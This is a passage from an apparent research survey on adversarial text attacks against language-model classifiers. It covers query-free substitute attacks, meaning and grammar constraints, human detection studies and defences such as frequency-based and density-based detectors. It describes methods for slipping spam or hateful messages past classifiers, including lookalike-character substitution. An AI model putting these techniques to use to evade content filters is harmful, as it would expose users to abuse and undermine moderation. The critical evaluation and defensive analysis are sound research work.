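Extraction still requires thousands of outputs from the victim model. *No Query, No Access, Yet Dangerous* (Wang, Liang et al., 2025) describes VDBA (victim data-based adversarial attack), which requires none. The attacker has only the unlabeled texts they want to edit. VDBA converts each text into a vector with a public language model, sorts the vectors into two clusters and trains a substitute model to tell the clusters apart. It then splits each cluster again and trains more substitutes on the parts.

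VDBA runs five existing attacks, including HotFlip and BAE, against every substitute. It keeps only edits that lower a substitute's score for the original cluster by at least 0.35 and have a similarity score of at least 0.85, then submits the edit with the best combination of score reduction and similarity. Wang and colleagues assume that an edit that moves a text out of its cluster will also change the label the victim assigns, but the method doesn't ensure this. For example, clusters of film reviews could separate comedies from documentaries, and an edit that moved a review from one cluster to the other might not change its sentiment label.

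The main victim models were fine-tuned DistilBERT and RoBERTa. SST5 consists of film reviews with five grades of sentiment, and Emotion consists of Twitter messages with six labels. The table shows how the attack success rate depended on the data used for the substitute models.

| Texts available to the attacker | SST5, DistilBERT | SST5, RoBERTa | Emotion, DistilBERT | Emotion, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
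| All test texts (2,210 or 2,000) | 52.1% | 45.0% | 43.2% | 42.1% |
| 40 texts | 46.6% | 38.5% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 5 texts | 45.3% | 36.5% | 27.4% | 27.6% |
| 1 text and a public emotion dataset | 50.4% | 39.5% | 33.6% | 30.2% |

On AG News, VDBA succeeded on 46.3% of items against DistilBERT and 41.5% against RoBERTa. Wang and colleagues call VDBA the best of the attacks they tested, but they limited the others to 35 accesses to the victim per text. On SST5 with DistilBERT, VDBA reached 52.08% and the strongest of the limited attacks reached 46.1%, a difference of 6 percentage points. In their abstract, Wang and colleagues describe the full 52.08% as an improvement.

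Wang and colleagues calculate these rates differently from the attack success rate defined earlier. They divide by all adversarial examples, including those made from texts that the victim may already have misclassified, and their formal definition requires only that the victim's label change. On SST5, a change from "positive" to "very positive" would count. They also tested adversarial SST5 reviews on RoBERTa victims trained on other datasets. The success rate was 85.7% against a model with 28 emotion labels and 19.4% against one that sorts questions into six types. A question classifier has no correct label for a film review, so success against it can mean only that the label changed.

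The results with five texts also raise doubts about the explanation. The reported training settings are batches of 32 and two passes through the data, so five texts allow only two updates to the substitute's weights, which is very little for a 12-layer model. Wang and colleagues also found that the choice of clustering method made little difference. Some of VDBA's success may therefore come from edits that would change almost any classifier's prediction, regardless of the boundary the substitute had learned. Comparing VDBA's edits with random edits of equal similarity would help to test this.

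In the paper, training a BERT victim on adversarial examples from the same five attacks worked fairly well as a defence, reducing VDBA's success rate from 49.8% to 22.3% on SST5 and from 46.2% to 23.9% on Emotion. The paper has no section on limitations.

Q-faker, the attack by Na and colleagues that keeps the first half of a text and generates the rest, uses labelled data instead of clusters. Its substitute is GPT-2 with an added classification layer of about 1,000 weights. The attacker trains only that layer, using a different dataset for the victim's task. For example, to attack a spam filter trained on the Assassin dataset, the attacker uses Enron emails. As GPT-2 generates each token, the attack adjusts the model's internal state ten times in the direction that raises the substitute's loss. The attacker submits one finished text without querying the victim.

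Q-faker's success against fine-tuned BERT varied widely between datasets. Its edits do not seem to have changed many true labels. In a sample of 50 pairs of original and edited texts from each of two datasets, human accuracy fell from 84% on the originals to 82% on the edited texts in a sensitive-information dataset, and from 97% to 94% in a spam dataset.

Another test is fairer to the other attacks than the ten-query comparison because they could query a BERT model without limit. Every attack then had to transfer to a convolutional network trained on different data. Q-faker succeeded on 64.6% of texts in a sensitive-information dataset, compared with 33.8% for BERT-ATTACK. The two tied at 49.4% on toxic messages, and no attack exceeded 6.4% on fake Amazon reviews. Q-faker's success rate varied across datasets by more than its lead over the other attacks.

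### Whether "query-free" attacks are black-box

Na and colleagues acknowledge that their attacker must know the victim's task. The attacker also needs a labelled dataset for that task. VDBA's attacker needs no labels, but in the main experiments the substitutes learned from the whole test set, which comes from the same collection as the victim's training data. When the attacker has only a single text, they have to identify its type and find a related public dataset.

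Both attacks count as black-box because neither attacker sees the victim's weights, outputs or training set. The assumption that the attacker knows the task is often realistic. A spammer, for example, knows what a spam filter is for and can download collections of spam. The assumption is less realistic when a company sorts support messages into private categories, because an outsider may not know the categories, let alone have examples of each.

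Wang and colleagues say that transfer attacks commonly train the substitute on the victim's own training set. An attack that does this is grey-box under NIST's definition. The attacks behind He and colleagues' matched rates are also grey-box if the attacker has been told the victim's base model. An attacker who has to guess the base model may get the mismatched rates instead.

"Query-free" describes only how often the attacker queries the victim model, so the threat model still has to specify the attacker's data and number of attempts. Without feedback, the attacker cannot tell which edits transferred. The number of attempts matters because a 45% success rate could be enough for a spammer who sends thousands of messages but is poor odds for someone posting a single comment.

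## How small changes are held to the same meaning and grammar

Replacing one word can reverse the meaning of a text, so limiting the size of an edit does not ensure that the true label stays the same. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) point out in *Elephant in the Room* that without separately requiring the label to stay the same, an attack could "fool" a sentiment classifier by replacing "amazing" with "awful".

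Suppose three replacements for "moving" in "a slow but moving film" each make the model answer negative. "Stirring" keeps the sense, and a reader would still call the review favourable. "Shifting" is a synonym of "moving" only in the sense of changing position, so "a slow but shifting film" makes little sense, and readers might disagree about whether it is praise. "Boring" changes the true label, so no attack has occurred. A program that checks only the model's label would count all three as successes.

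Attack programs test each edit against constraints. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) sorts these constraints into four kinds: meaning, grammar, overlap with the original wording, and whether a reader would suspect an edit. An edited text counts as an adversarial example only if it fools the classifier and meets every constraint the attack applies.

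### Counting changes

Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. It suits attacks that use typos, since readers can usually recover a word with one wrong letter. It can be badly misleading when whole words are replaced. Changing "moving" to "boring" takes two edits, and changing it to "stirring" takes five. A limit of three edits would therefore allow "boring", which changes the true label, and forbid "stirring", which preserves it.

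All three swaps have a perturbation rate of 20%, so the rate can't be used to tell them apart either. Even in a long text, a low rate doesn't ensure that the meaning is preserved. Adding "not" to a 200-word review changes about 0.5% of the words but may reverse the verdict.

BLEU, a machine translation score, measures how many words and short phrases two texts share. Xu and colleagues found that HotFlip's edits to short Yelp reviews had high BLEU scores even though crowd workers considered them poor paraphrases. All of these measures limit the size of an edit without checking whether it preserves the text's meaning.

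### Comparing the meanings of words

Word-embedding similarity compares the vectors of the original word and its replacement. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between the vectors *u* and *v*, which is 1 when they point in the same direction:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Ordinary word vectors reflect the contexts in which words appear. Antonyms such as "good" and "bad" share many contexts, so their vectors can lie close together. TextFooler uses counter-fitted vectors, which are adjusted to bring synonyms closer together and push antonyms apart.

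Related words that aren't antonyms can cause the same problem. *Model Robustness with Text Classification* (Singh, Joshi and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack on product-review classifiers as preserving meaning. The attack requires a replacement adjective to have the same polarity (positive or negative) as the original, a cosine similarity to it above 0.45, and a probability above 0.001 in that position according to BERT. One of the resulting rules replaces "first" with "second". If a complaint about the first cable becomes a complaint about the second, its meaning has changed, though its true label probably hasn't.

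Counter-fitting still gives each word only one vector, so it can't separate a word's different senses. "Shifting" is as close to "moving" in a film review as it is in a sentence about furniture. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, measured how often an attack called PWWS picks a synonym for the wrong sense. PWWS takes its replacements from WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms, one set for each sense. In "I highly recommend it", "commend" fits the sense of "recommend", but PWWS could also choose "urge", which belongs to another sense.

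Chiang and Lee examined 4,140 news items that PWWS had edited to fool a fine-tuned BERT classifier. PWWS replaced 26,600 words, 75.4% with a synonym of the wrong sense and only 20.2% with one of the right sense. Most of the other replacements were different forms of the same word. A program decided which sense each original word had, and such programs make mistakes. WordNet also draws fine distinctions between senses, so some "wrong" synonyms may read acceptably. The gap is still too large for these two problems to explain fully.

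Other sources of replacements contained even fewer synonyms. For words that TextFooler had replaced in news items, Chiang and Lee collected the 30 nearest words in the counter-fitted vectors. On average, 0.22 of the 30 were synonyms for the right sense of the word, 1.01 were synonyms for a wrong sense, and 27.22 were neither synonyms, antonyms nor forms of the original word. BERT's top 30 predictions contained, on average, at most 0.14 synonyms for the right sense, and about one antonym for every 11 to 17 words. None of these candidates had been filtered yet, so the quality of the finished text depends heavily on the later checks.

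### Comparing whole sentences

The similarity score is the cosine between a sentence encoder's vectors for the original and the edited text. The score takes context into account, so in principle it could rule out changing "moving" to "shifting" in "a slow but moving film" while allowing the same change in "the moving crowd". But encoders only approximate human judgements. Morris and colleagues cite a correlation with human similarity ratings of 0.782 for the encoder that TextFooler uses, and 0.865 for a version of BERT trained for the purpose.

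Similarity thresholds vary widely between attacks. *BERT is Robust!* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) lists minimum scores of 0.2 for BERT-ATTACK, 0.878 for TextFooler and 0.936 for BAE. PWWS has no minimum. TextFooler's paper gives its threshold as 0.841, but its scale uses the angle between embeddings rather than its cosine, so the same pair of texts gets a different score. Scores from different encoders are also not comparable.

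The amount of text given to the encoder also matters. According to Chiang and Lee, BERT-ATTACK compares whole texts, while TextFooler and BAE compare only the replaced word and seven words on either side. In a 200-word review, one bad replacement may barely change the vector for the whole text. A short window gives the replacement more weight, but it can leave out a distant word that determines the meaning.

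### Checking grammar and fluency

"Stirring", "shifting" and "boring" can all be adjectives, so all three would pass a part-of-speech check. The check also depends on a tagger that makes mistakes. TextFooler has such a check, but Morris and colleagues show that it changed "A grating, emaciated flick" to "A grates, lanky flick".

Grammar checkers catch some of these errors. Morris and colleagues ran edited texts through LanguageTool, an open-source checker with thousands of hand-written rules. For 50% of TextFooler's successful edits, it found more errors in the edited text than in the original. Many were errors that people rarely make. Across 3,115 texts edited by two attacks, cases of "a" or "an" before a plural word rose from 20 to 294, and phrases such as "to knew" rose from 2 to 123.

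Rules can't cover everything, though. Chiang and Lee found that LanguageTool misses most wrongly inflected verbs. A grammar checker also can't flag "boring", because the word is grammatical.

Perplexity measures how surprising a language model finds a text. For a text of *n* words, it is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(w_i \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{i-1})\right)$$

If a language model gave every word in a text a probability of 1 in 20, the text's perplexity would be 20. Awkward text usually has a higher perplexity than fluent text, but so does correct text with rare words. A language model might well assign a higher probability to "boring film" than to "stirring film", and a limit on perplexity would then more readily allow the swap that changes the true label.

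To score fluency, Xu and colleagues first tried a BERT model trained to judge whether sentences are acceptable English, but it rated jumbled strings of words as very acceptable. They then used the probability that a language model gives to the whole sentence, adjusted for length. This agreed well with crowd workers' ratings of how natural the edited texts sounded.

### When people set the thresholds

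A threshold is useful to the extent that people accept the edits it allows. Morris and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate, from 1 to 5, how strongly they agreed that the changes to a passage preserved its meaning. They sampled 100 successful edits for each combination of attack and dataset and collected ten ratings for each edit. They counted meaning as preserved if the average was at least 4, or "agree". TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28, closer to "not sure". Those of GeneticAttack, an earlier attack that evolves a population of edited texts, averaged 2.70.

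When people judge whether a change preserves meaning, their answers depend on how the question is worded. Morris and colleagues argue that people asked whether two passages are "similar" tend to say yes when most of the words match, even if the one changed word alters the meaning. Earlier evaluations had often asked this question.

Morris and colleagues then used human ratings to choose new thresholds. Crowd workers first judged whether replacing one word with another would generally preserve a sentence's meaning. Their judgments led to a minimum word similarity of 0.9. The researchers give TextFooler's minimum as 0.5, although the TextFooler paper lists it as 0.7. With the new word threshold in place, people rated edited texts at five levels of sentence similarity. On average, they agreed that the meaning was preserved at 0.98. This score comes from a BERT-based encoder, so it is not directly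 comparable to TextFooler's 0.878.

Morris and colleagues added LanguageTool to these two thresholds and left TextFooler's search method unchanged. The table shows the results against fine-tuned BERT, including those with each constraint removed in turn.

| | IMDB | Yelp | MR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning rating, original TextFooler | 3.41 | 3.05 | 3.37 |
| Meaning rating, stricter version | 4.06 | 3.94 | 4.18 |
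| Success rate, original TextFooler | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% |
| Success rate, stricter version | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% |
| Stricter version without the word threshold | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% |
| Stricter version without the sentence threshold | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% |
| Stricter version without the grammar checker | 15.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% |

The word-similarity requirement accounted for most of the drop in the attack's success. Without it, the attack succeeded on 87.1% of IMDB reviews, even though every edit still had to reach a sentence similarity of 0.98 and satisfy the grammar checker. IMDB reviews are long, so a few bad replacements may barely change an encoder's output. The grammar checker had little effect on success. The stricter version of the attack recorded zero grammatical errors, but this is weak evidence of good grammar because LanguageTool both filtered the texts and counted the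 errors.

Of ten randomly chosen MR reviews, TextFooler fooled BERT on nine and the stricter version fooled it on one. The review that the stricter version succeeded on praised a film's "clever bits" but called it only partly satisfying. The stricter version changed "bits" to "traits", while the original TextFooler changed it to "smithereens". BERT had labelled the unedited review negative with a score of only 60.8%, so the review was already close to the decision boundary.

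Constraints also matter more than the choice of search method. In a separate comparison on MR, Morris and colleagues ran TextFooler's greedy search and GeneticAttack's evolutionary search under each set of constraints. With TextFooler's original constraints, the greedy search succeeded on 91.1% of reviews and the evolutionary search on 95.0%. With the stricter constraints, those rates fell to 10.6% and 12.0%. The evolutionary search used more than 40 times as many queries to achieve its slightly higher success rates. TextFooler's paper had reported a higher success rate than GeneticAttack's, but Morris and colleagues attribute that gain to looser constraints.

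Despite the low rates, BERT may still be vulnerable on the remaining reviews, because thresholds high enough to reach an average rating of 4 also reject many acceptable replacements. HotFlip's word-level rules, under which it fooled a model on just 2% of reviews, may have had the same effect.

### Rating one replacement at a time

Hauser and colleagues tested four attacks on BERT models fine-tuned for AG News and for Yelp reviews of fewer than 80 words. Crowd workers saw individual replacements, either alone or within an 11-word window, and rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the change preserved the meaning. Ten workers rated each replacement. The last column shows the share of replacements, seen in context, with an average rating above 5 ("somewhat agree").

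| | Average rating, words alone | Average rating, in context | Rated above 5 in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-ATTACK | 2.27 | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 1.64 | 1.85 | 3% |

PWWS's ratings fell the most when workers saw the context, which fits Chiang and Lee's finding that it often picks a synonym for the wrong sense of a word. BAE, which takes its replacements from BERT's predictions, had the lowest ratings despite having the highest sentence-similarity threshold of the four attacks.

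Most attacks replace several words, so Hauser and colleagues estimated how often every replacement in a text would be acceptable. If *p(i)* is the share of successful attacks that replace *i* words and *q* is the share of acceptable replacements, the estimate is

$$P(\text{valid attack}) \approx \sum_i p(i)\, q^i$$

For TextFooler, *q* is about 0.24, so an attack would be valid about 24% of the time with one replacement, 6% with two and 1% with three. Overall, the estimated share of valid attacks was around 4% for TextFooler, slightly less for PWWS, below 2% for BERT-ATTACK and about 1% for BAE. The paper therefore claims that between 96% and 99% of the attacks do not preserve meaning.

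The formula treats replacements in the same text as independent. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that they are not, but argue that the estimates are more likely to be too high than too low, partly because readers object more as changes accumulate. The estimates could also be too low, because some texts are full of words with good synonyms and others have hardly any, so acceptable replacements may cluster. In the extreme case where a text's replacements were either all acceptable or all unacceptable, roughly 24% of TextFooler's attacks would be valid. The poor ratings of individual replacements are firmer evidence than the 96% to 99% range, which is best read as a rough calculation.

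Hauser and colleagues also measured TextFooler's success under different constraints. For example, they changed its sentence check to compare each new version with the original text instead of the text as edited so far.

| Constraints on TextFooler | Success on AG News | Success on Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 84.99% | 90.47% |
| No sentence check | 88.79% | 91.40% |
| Same thresholds, compared with the original text | 24.95% | 49.22% |
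| Word similarity 0.7, sentence similarity 0.85 | 22.52% | 42.59% |
| Word similarity 0.7, sentence similarity 0.90 | 11.63% | 25.18% |
| Word similarity 0.8, sentence similarity 0.90 | 7.51% | 11.09% |

The published sentence check barely limited the attack, since removing it raised the success rate by less than four percentage points. Comparing each altered version with the original text, at the same thresholds, eliminated most of the successful attacks on AG News and nearly half of those on Yelp. Readers can learn little from a threshold unless they also know which two texts are being compared.

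The other attacks were just as sensitive to constraints. When Hauser and colleagues required a word similarity of at least 0.5, BERT-ATTACK's success on AG News fell from 79.43% to 20.72% and BAE's from 14.27% to 0.32%. Few of the words BERT proposes are close to the original word in the counter-fitted vectors.

TextFooler also tends to introduce rare words. On AG News, the median word it replaced appeared 736 times in the training data, and the median replacement 18 times. Some of its attacks may succeed because the replacements were rare in training. Consistent with this, training BERT on texts with random replacements from the counter-fitted vectors reduced TextFooler's success from 84.99% to 52.37% on AG News and from 90.47% to 29.79% on Yelp.

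### Texts that pass both thresholds

Recent attacks often have to meet stricter limits to count as successful. *OASIS* (Chen, Xiao and Liang, 2026) allows at most 10% of the words to change, requires a similarity score of at least 0.9 and sets a budget of 1,000 queries. It runs three existing label-only attacks in a fixed order, each starting again from the original text, until one produces an edit that changes the label and meets the word-change and similarity limits. Chen and colleagues chose the attacks and their order by testing combinations on MR reviews with BERT as the victim model.

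OASIS changed the label that a fine-tuned version of the language model Qwen2.5 gave to 42.0% of the SST-2 texts the model had classified correctly, compared with 37.5% for the best single attack. Its success rate was 64.2% on longer Yelp reviews and 41.2% on AG News. These rates are much higher than TextFooler's under the stricter constraints of Morris and colleagues, but the two tests used different models, encoders and search methods. OASIS's overall limits also do not set a minimum word similarity, the constraint that had restricted TextFooler most.

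The published examples come from attacks on DistilBERT, and several are not idiomatic English. One accepted text begins "smoothly speaking we 're in all of me territory again", and another begins "warmly found in its ability to spoof". A third, which begins "coldly are now two signs that", is ungrammatical. The first text has 18 words, counting "'re" as one, so replacing one word changes less than 6% of the text. All three met the limits on changed words and similarity, but neither limit checks grammar.

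The true label may well be unchanged in these cases. The "smoothly speaking" text later criticizes the actor as "no steve martin", and changing the first word doesn't affect that criticism. However, Chen and colleagues judge quality only by the share of changed words and a similarity score from the same program that filters the edits. Neither measure shows how many of the 42.0% kept their true label.

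The 10% limit also forbids any change to a text of fewer than ten words, since changing even one word out of nine is a change of 11.1%. *OASIS* reports an average length of eight words for SST-2, but the successful edits changed 6.8% of the words on average, which is possible only if the edited texts averaged about 15 words or more. The average of eight might describe the training set, which contains many short phrases, rather than the sentences under attack. If the test set did contain many texts of fewer than ten words, the model would appear robust on them only because the limit allowed no edits.

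### Whether readers still assign the original label

Papers that introduce attacks often answer such criticism by noting that human readers still assign the original label. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), which introduced GeneticAttack and used it against models for IMDB sentiment and language inference, reports that human evaluators classified its examples correctly and found them similar to the originals. If the true label stays the same, the edited text is an adversarial example under the basic definition, even if some of the meaning has changed.

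Whether readers still give an edited text its original label depends on the dataset and the attack. The evidence that they do is good on IMDB, where volunteers gave about 91% of LBA's edited reviews their original label. On the much shorter MR reviews, the evidence conflicts. In TextFooler's own evaluation, the labels for original and edited texts agreed 92% of the time, but the labels for LBA's edited texts agreed with the dataset's labels only 70% of the time. On AG News, crowd workers were nearly as accurate on HotFlip's edited items as on the originals, but those edits changed letters, which readers can mentally correct more easily than a wrong word.

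Xu and colleagues asked crowd workers for the sentiment of Yelp reviews that HotFlip, TextFooler and a third attack had edited to fool a recurrent network. They concluded that all three attacks partly "cheat" by changing the sentiment itself. However, agreement with the original sentiment rose for HotFlip and TextFooler when the attacks were made stronger, which qualifies this conclusion. In a larger study, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), 378 participants assessed over 3,000 texts from three datasets and nine attacks. It concludes that existing attacks are ineffective where people interact with the system, but this is based partly on how often participants recognised the edits.

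An attack can succeed because its edit changes the text's correct label. Morris and colleagues give an example from a favourable review, in which TextFooler changed "beautifully articulated portrayals" to "terribly jointed portrayals". BERT changed its answer from positive to negative, and many readers would do the same. In another example, TextFooler changed "powerful enough" to "pompous enough" in a description of a story that leaves the screen sizzling. TextFooler's similarity checks accepted both edits.

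The favourable and unfavourable findings are compatible, because edits can change a review's meaning without changing its true label. A review can lose a joke, gain a grammatical error and praise a different scene, and still be positive. If 92% of TextFooler's successful edits to MR reviews kept the true label, its success rate of 86.6% in the tests by Morris and colleagues would fall only to about 80%. Requiring people to agree that the meaning survived reduced it to 10.6%. The 80% is rough, since the 92% comes from 100 reviews that TextFooler had edited to fool a different model, but the gap is far too wide for that to explain it. The 80% figure is relevant to an attacker who needs only a wrong label, while the 10.6% figure is relevant to someone whose text must still say the same thing, such as a student trying to get a copied essay past a plagiarism checker.

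## Whether preserving meaning and grammar avoids detection

Papers often justify preserving meaning and grammar as a way to keep an attack hidden. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* argues that edits with invalid words or syntax errors are unlikely to work against a real system because people and grammar checkers easily spot such errors. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) says that an attack must be hard for people to notice. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) describes edits as subtle enough to evade human detection.

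The argument has three premises:

1. A person or a program inspects the text.
2. The inspector notices broken grammar or altered meaning.
3. Once the inspector notices, the attack fails.

If all three hold, a successful edit has to preserve both grammar and meaning. Each premise holds in some settings and fails in others.

### Validity, usefulness and stealth

Avoiding detection, or stealth, is one reason to preserve meaning, and validity is another. By definition, an adversarial example must keep its true label, even if nobody ever reads it.

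A third reason is usefulness, because the edited text must still say what its sender wants to say. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, point out that changing a hateful message to "It's okay" would get it past a hate-speech classifier but defeat the sender's purpose. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, argue that real attackers have two goals, to get past the filter and to convey their meaning. (This is not the group behind OASIS.)

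An edit can meet one of these requirements and fail another. Suppose someone wants to edit "a slow but moving film" and keep its praise. "A slow but m0ving film" keeps the label and the praise, but anyone can see the zero. "A slow but short film" looks ordinary to a reader who hasn't seen the original, but it no longer says that the film is moving.

Inspectors usually see a text without its original, so they can notice odd language but cannot tell what has changed. Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2024), in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, note that researchers can test whether an image edit is invisible by showing both versions side by side, but that a changed word is usually obvious in such a comparison. They study whether a reader who sees only one version of a text suspects that a computer altered it. Ratings of how well an edit preserves the original meaning do not measure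 this suspicion.

Sometimes the inspector does have the original. Chai and colleagues describe a user who rewords a message after a platform flags it. If the platform keeps flagged messages, it can compare the new version with the old one, which makes an edit that stays close to the original easier to catch. A plagiarism checker can make the same comparison when its collection includes the copied essay.

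### Whether anyone inspects the text

*Perturbations in the Wild* states that robust systems often include software or people to detect and remove edits. This reasonably describes a well-defended system, but it does not show how many deployed classifiers have such checks. For example, a company that runs a sentiment classifier over 100,000 reviews to track average opinion may never have anyone read a particular review.

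On a social media platform, people may read a message only after the classifier has let it through, but their reactions can still matter to the attacker. Someone who receives a strangely worded phishing email may delete it, so the attack fails even though it fooled the filter. By contrast, an insult with a misspelled word still reaches its target.

Edits that people miss can also be easy for a program to detect. In an example from Chai and colleagues, an attacker replaces letters in a hateful message with near-identical letters from other alphabets, including Cyrillic and Cherokee. The message looks the same to a reader, and its grammar and meaning are intact. In a test they cite, lookalike and invisible characters reduced the accuracy of an ALBERT-based hate-speech classifier from 91.8% to 13.1%. Yet a program that checks character codes could find such letters immediately. *Perturbations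 in the Wild* notes more generally that defenders can reuse an attack's fixed rules to detect its edits.

### How often readers notice

In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy tested nine attacks that replace, insert or merge words. The attacks had fooled DistilBERT sentiment classifiers on film and service reviews of up to 50 words. In the first part of the questionnaire, each of the 378 participants judged five edited and five unedited reviews, one at a time, and never saw two versions of the same review. The introduction defined computer-altered text as text in which a program has replaced some words.

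Participants judged 60.33% of the edited reviews to be computer-altered, compared with 21.43% of the unedited ones. The table shows five of the attacks. FGA is a faster version of GeneticAttack. For the last column, participants saw the original and edited texts together.

| | Judged computer-altered | Given the dataset's label | Meaning preserved (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited reviews | 21.4% | 88.8% | Not applicable |
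| FGA | 46.5% | 84.2% | 2.67 |
| BAE | 50.6% | 55.4% | 1.70 |
| TextFooler | 61.5% | 85.9% | 2.47 |
| BERT-ATTACK | 63.9% | 71.1% | 2.07 |
| PWWS | 65.5% | 74.8% | 2.09 |
| All nine attacks | 60.3% | 71.9% | 2.11 |

BAE's edits often changed a review's meaning without looking suspicious. Participants judged about half of its reviews to be human-written, but gave them the dataset's label only slightly more often than chance. TextFooler's reviews usually kept their label, but participants suspected most of them. FGA did well on both measures, perhaps partly because it can change at most 20% of the words. Across the study, suspicion rose with the share of words changed.

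Participants were also more suspicious of edited texts they found unclear. They judged 86.8% of these to be computer-altered, but only 25.5% of the edited texts they found very clear, which is close to the rate for unedited reviews. The same person gave both answers, so suspicion may have lowered the clarity ratings, rather than unclear writing raising suspicion.

The study's finding on grammar is less reliable. Dyrmishi and colleagues report that participants suspected 44.6% of the edited texts with grammar errors and 73.0% of those without, and conclude that grammar does not explain suspicion. But participants were asked whether the text respects grammar rules, so "yes" meant no errors. If the researchers read "yes" as "has errors", ungrammatical texts actually raised more suspicion.

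Two other results make it more likely that the answers were swapped. Participants reported the most errors for CLARE, an attack that can also insert and merge words, when they saw its texts alone, but the fewest added errors when they compared its texts with the originals. BERT-ATTACK showed the opposite pattern. Participants also reported fewer errors as attacks changed more words, while the grammar checker LanguageTool found more.

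Tonni and colleagues found much less suspicion. They told crowd workers that an algorithm had altered some of the sentences, then asked them to rate short film reviews from 1 (very confident that a human wrote the text without computer alteration) to 5 (very confident that a computer altered it). Four attacks on BERT, including one that makes typos, produced the altered reviews.

Raters judged 27% of the edited reviews and 17% of the originals to be probably or certainly altered. The rate for TextFooler was 21%, and the difference between its average rating and that of the originals narrowly missed statistical significance. The rate for BAE was 35%, the highest of the four attacks, whereas the earlier study found BAE's edits harder to detect than TextFooler's. Three people rated each of the 315 sentences, and all three gave the same score on only 43.

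If any rating above 1 counts as suspicion, the rate rises to 71% for edited reviews and 61% for originals. Tonni and colleagues consider this way of counting closer to the 60.33% in the earlier study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, but the rate for originals is far above that study's 21.43%. Either way of counting leaves a gap of 10 percentage points between edited and original reviews, compared with 39 points in the earlier study.

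Using a five-point scale instead of a yes-or-no question may explain part of the difference, as may the choice of participants and attacks. Tonni and colleagues also ran a smaller survey in which they told workers that most of the sentences had been altered. The average rating rose from 2.35 to 2.60, but the ranking of the attacks did not change.

Both studies prompted people to look for alterations. Someone reading reviews to choose a film probably wouldn't look for them, so the rates may overstate how often ordinary readers become suspicious. A trained moderator who sees many edited texts might do better than the participants.

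Some edits are also much easier to notice than others, which an average detection rate hides. Tonni and colleagues reproduce votes from the study by Morris and colleagues, in which ten people judged each text. When TextFooler changed "really rather special" to "really rather singular", one of the ten suspected the original and one suspected the edited version. When it changed "paper thin supporting characters" to "paper lean favours qualities", the number who suspected the text rose from one to seven.

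### What software can detect

Automatic checks can find patterns that readers miss. For example, an attack may replace a common word with one that is rare in the classifier's training data. A detector can replace rare words with common ones of similar meaning and measure how much the prediction changes.

In the TextFooler example, "a slow but stirring film" had a positive score of 0.46 and so a negative score of 0.54. Suppose "stirring" is rare in the training data and the detector replaces it with "moving". This restores the original review, which has a negative score of 0.08. A drop of 0.46 after one synonym change suggests that the negative label depended on an unusual word. A genuine complaint about a "turgid" film would probably stay negative if "dull" replaced "turgid". Chen and colleagues cite a 2021 detector by Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues that uses frequency-guided word substitutions.

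The defender must choose how large a fall triggers an alarm. A lower threshold catches more edited texts but also flags more genuine ones, so a detection rate is informative only when reported with the false-positive rate at the same threshold.

Density estimation uses the classifier's internal vector for the text instead of its words. The defender collects the vectors of genuine training texts and works out where those with each label usually lie. For label *c*, let *μ_c* be the average vector and *Σ_c* the covariance matrix, which describes how widely the vectors spread in each direction. The distance of a new vector *h* from the group is

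$$d_c(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma_c^{-1}\,(h-\mu_c)}$$

The detector flags a text if its distance from the group whose label it received exceeds a threshold. Suppose, for simplicity, that each vector has two numbers and that genuine negative reviews follow a normal distribution centred on (−2, 0), with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each direction. An edited review that the model labels negative but places at (−0.3, 0) is 3.4 standard deviations from the centre. Only about 3 in 1,000 genuine negative reviews lie that far away.

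The edited review might be fluent and still be flagged. Many attacks stop as soon as the label changes, which can leave the text near the decision boundary, where there may be few genuine examples. Some honest reviews with mixed opinions will also lie there, and the detector would flag them too. An attacker who continued past the boundary might move the review's vector closer to the centre of the negative group.

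A defender can also flag texts with unusually high perplexity, which catches some awkward substitutions. But "a slow but stirring film" may have low perplexity under a language model trained on billions of words and still be unusual compared with the few thousand reviews used to fine-tune a classifier. Hauser and colleagues conclude that synonym attacks search for texts unlike the fine-tuning data. An attack can therefore pass a perplexity check and still leave a pattern that another detector could find.

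Chen and colleagues tested an attack that inserts spaces, changes letters and adds irrelevant words. It broke grammar more severely than the established attacks, but a language model rated its texts as more fluent. They suspect this is because the language model was trained on a lot of informal writing. Repetition may also have contributed, because the attack can add phrases such as "peace peace peace", and a language model can easily predict a repeated word.

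Grammar checkers can also miss many edits. In the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, LanguageTool found errors in only 17.7% of the edited texts. A filter that rejected every text it flagged would have let through more than four in five of the edited texts, while also rejecting genuine reviews that contain mistakes.

### Traces left by the search

A black-box attacker who searches by querying the victim model exposes the intermediate versions of the text as well as the final one. In the TextFooler example, the attacker submitted eight versions of the same short review. A service that kept each account's recent submissions could compare new texts with earlier ones and flag accounts that send many near-copies, without having to judge whether any single text looked strange.

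Preserving meaning does not hide the similarity among an attack's queries and may increase it, because trial edits that stay closer to the original also resemble one another more. A label-only attack that begins with a heavily altered text may look less repetitive at first, but it then submits many small variations as it restores the original words.

A white-box attacker can run the whole search on a private copy of the model and submit only the final adversarial text. An attacker with a substitute model can do the same, although training the substitute may require querying the target model. Those queries don't have to resemble one another.

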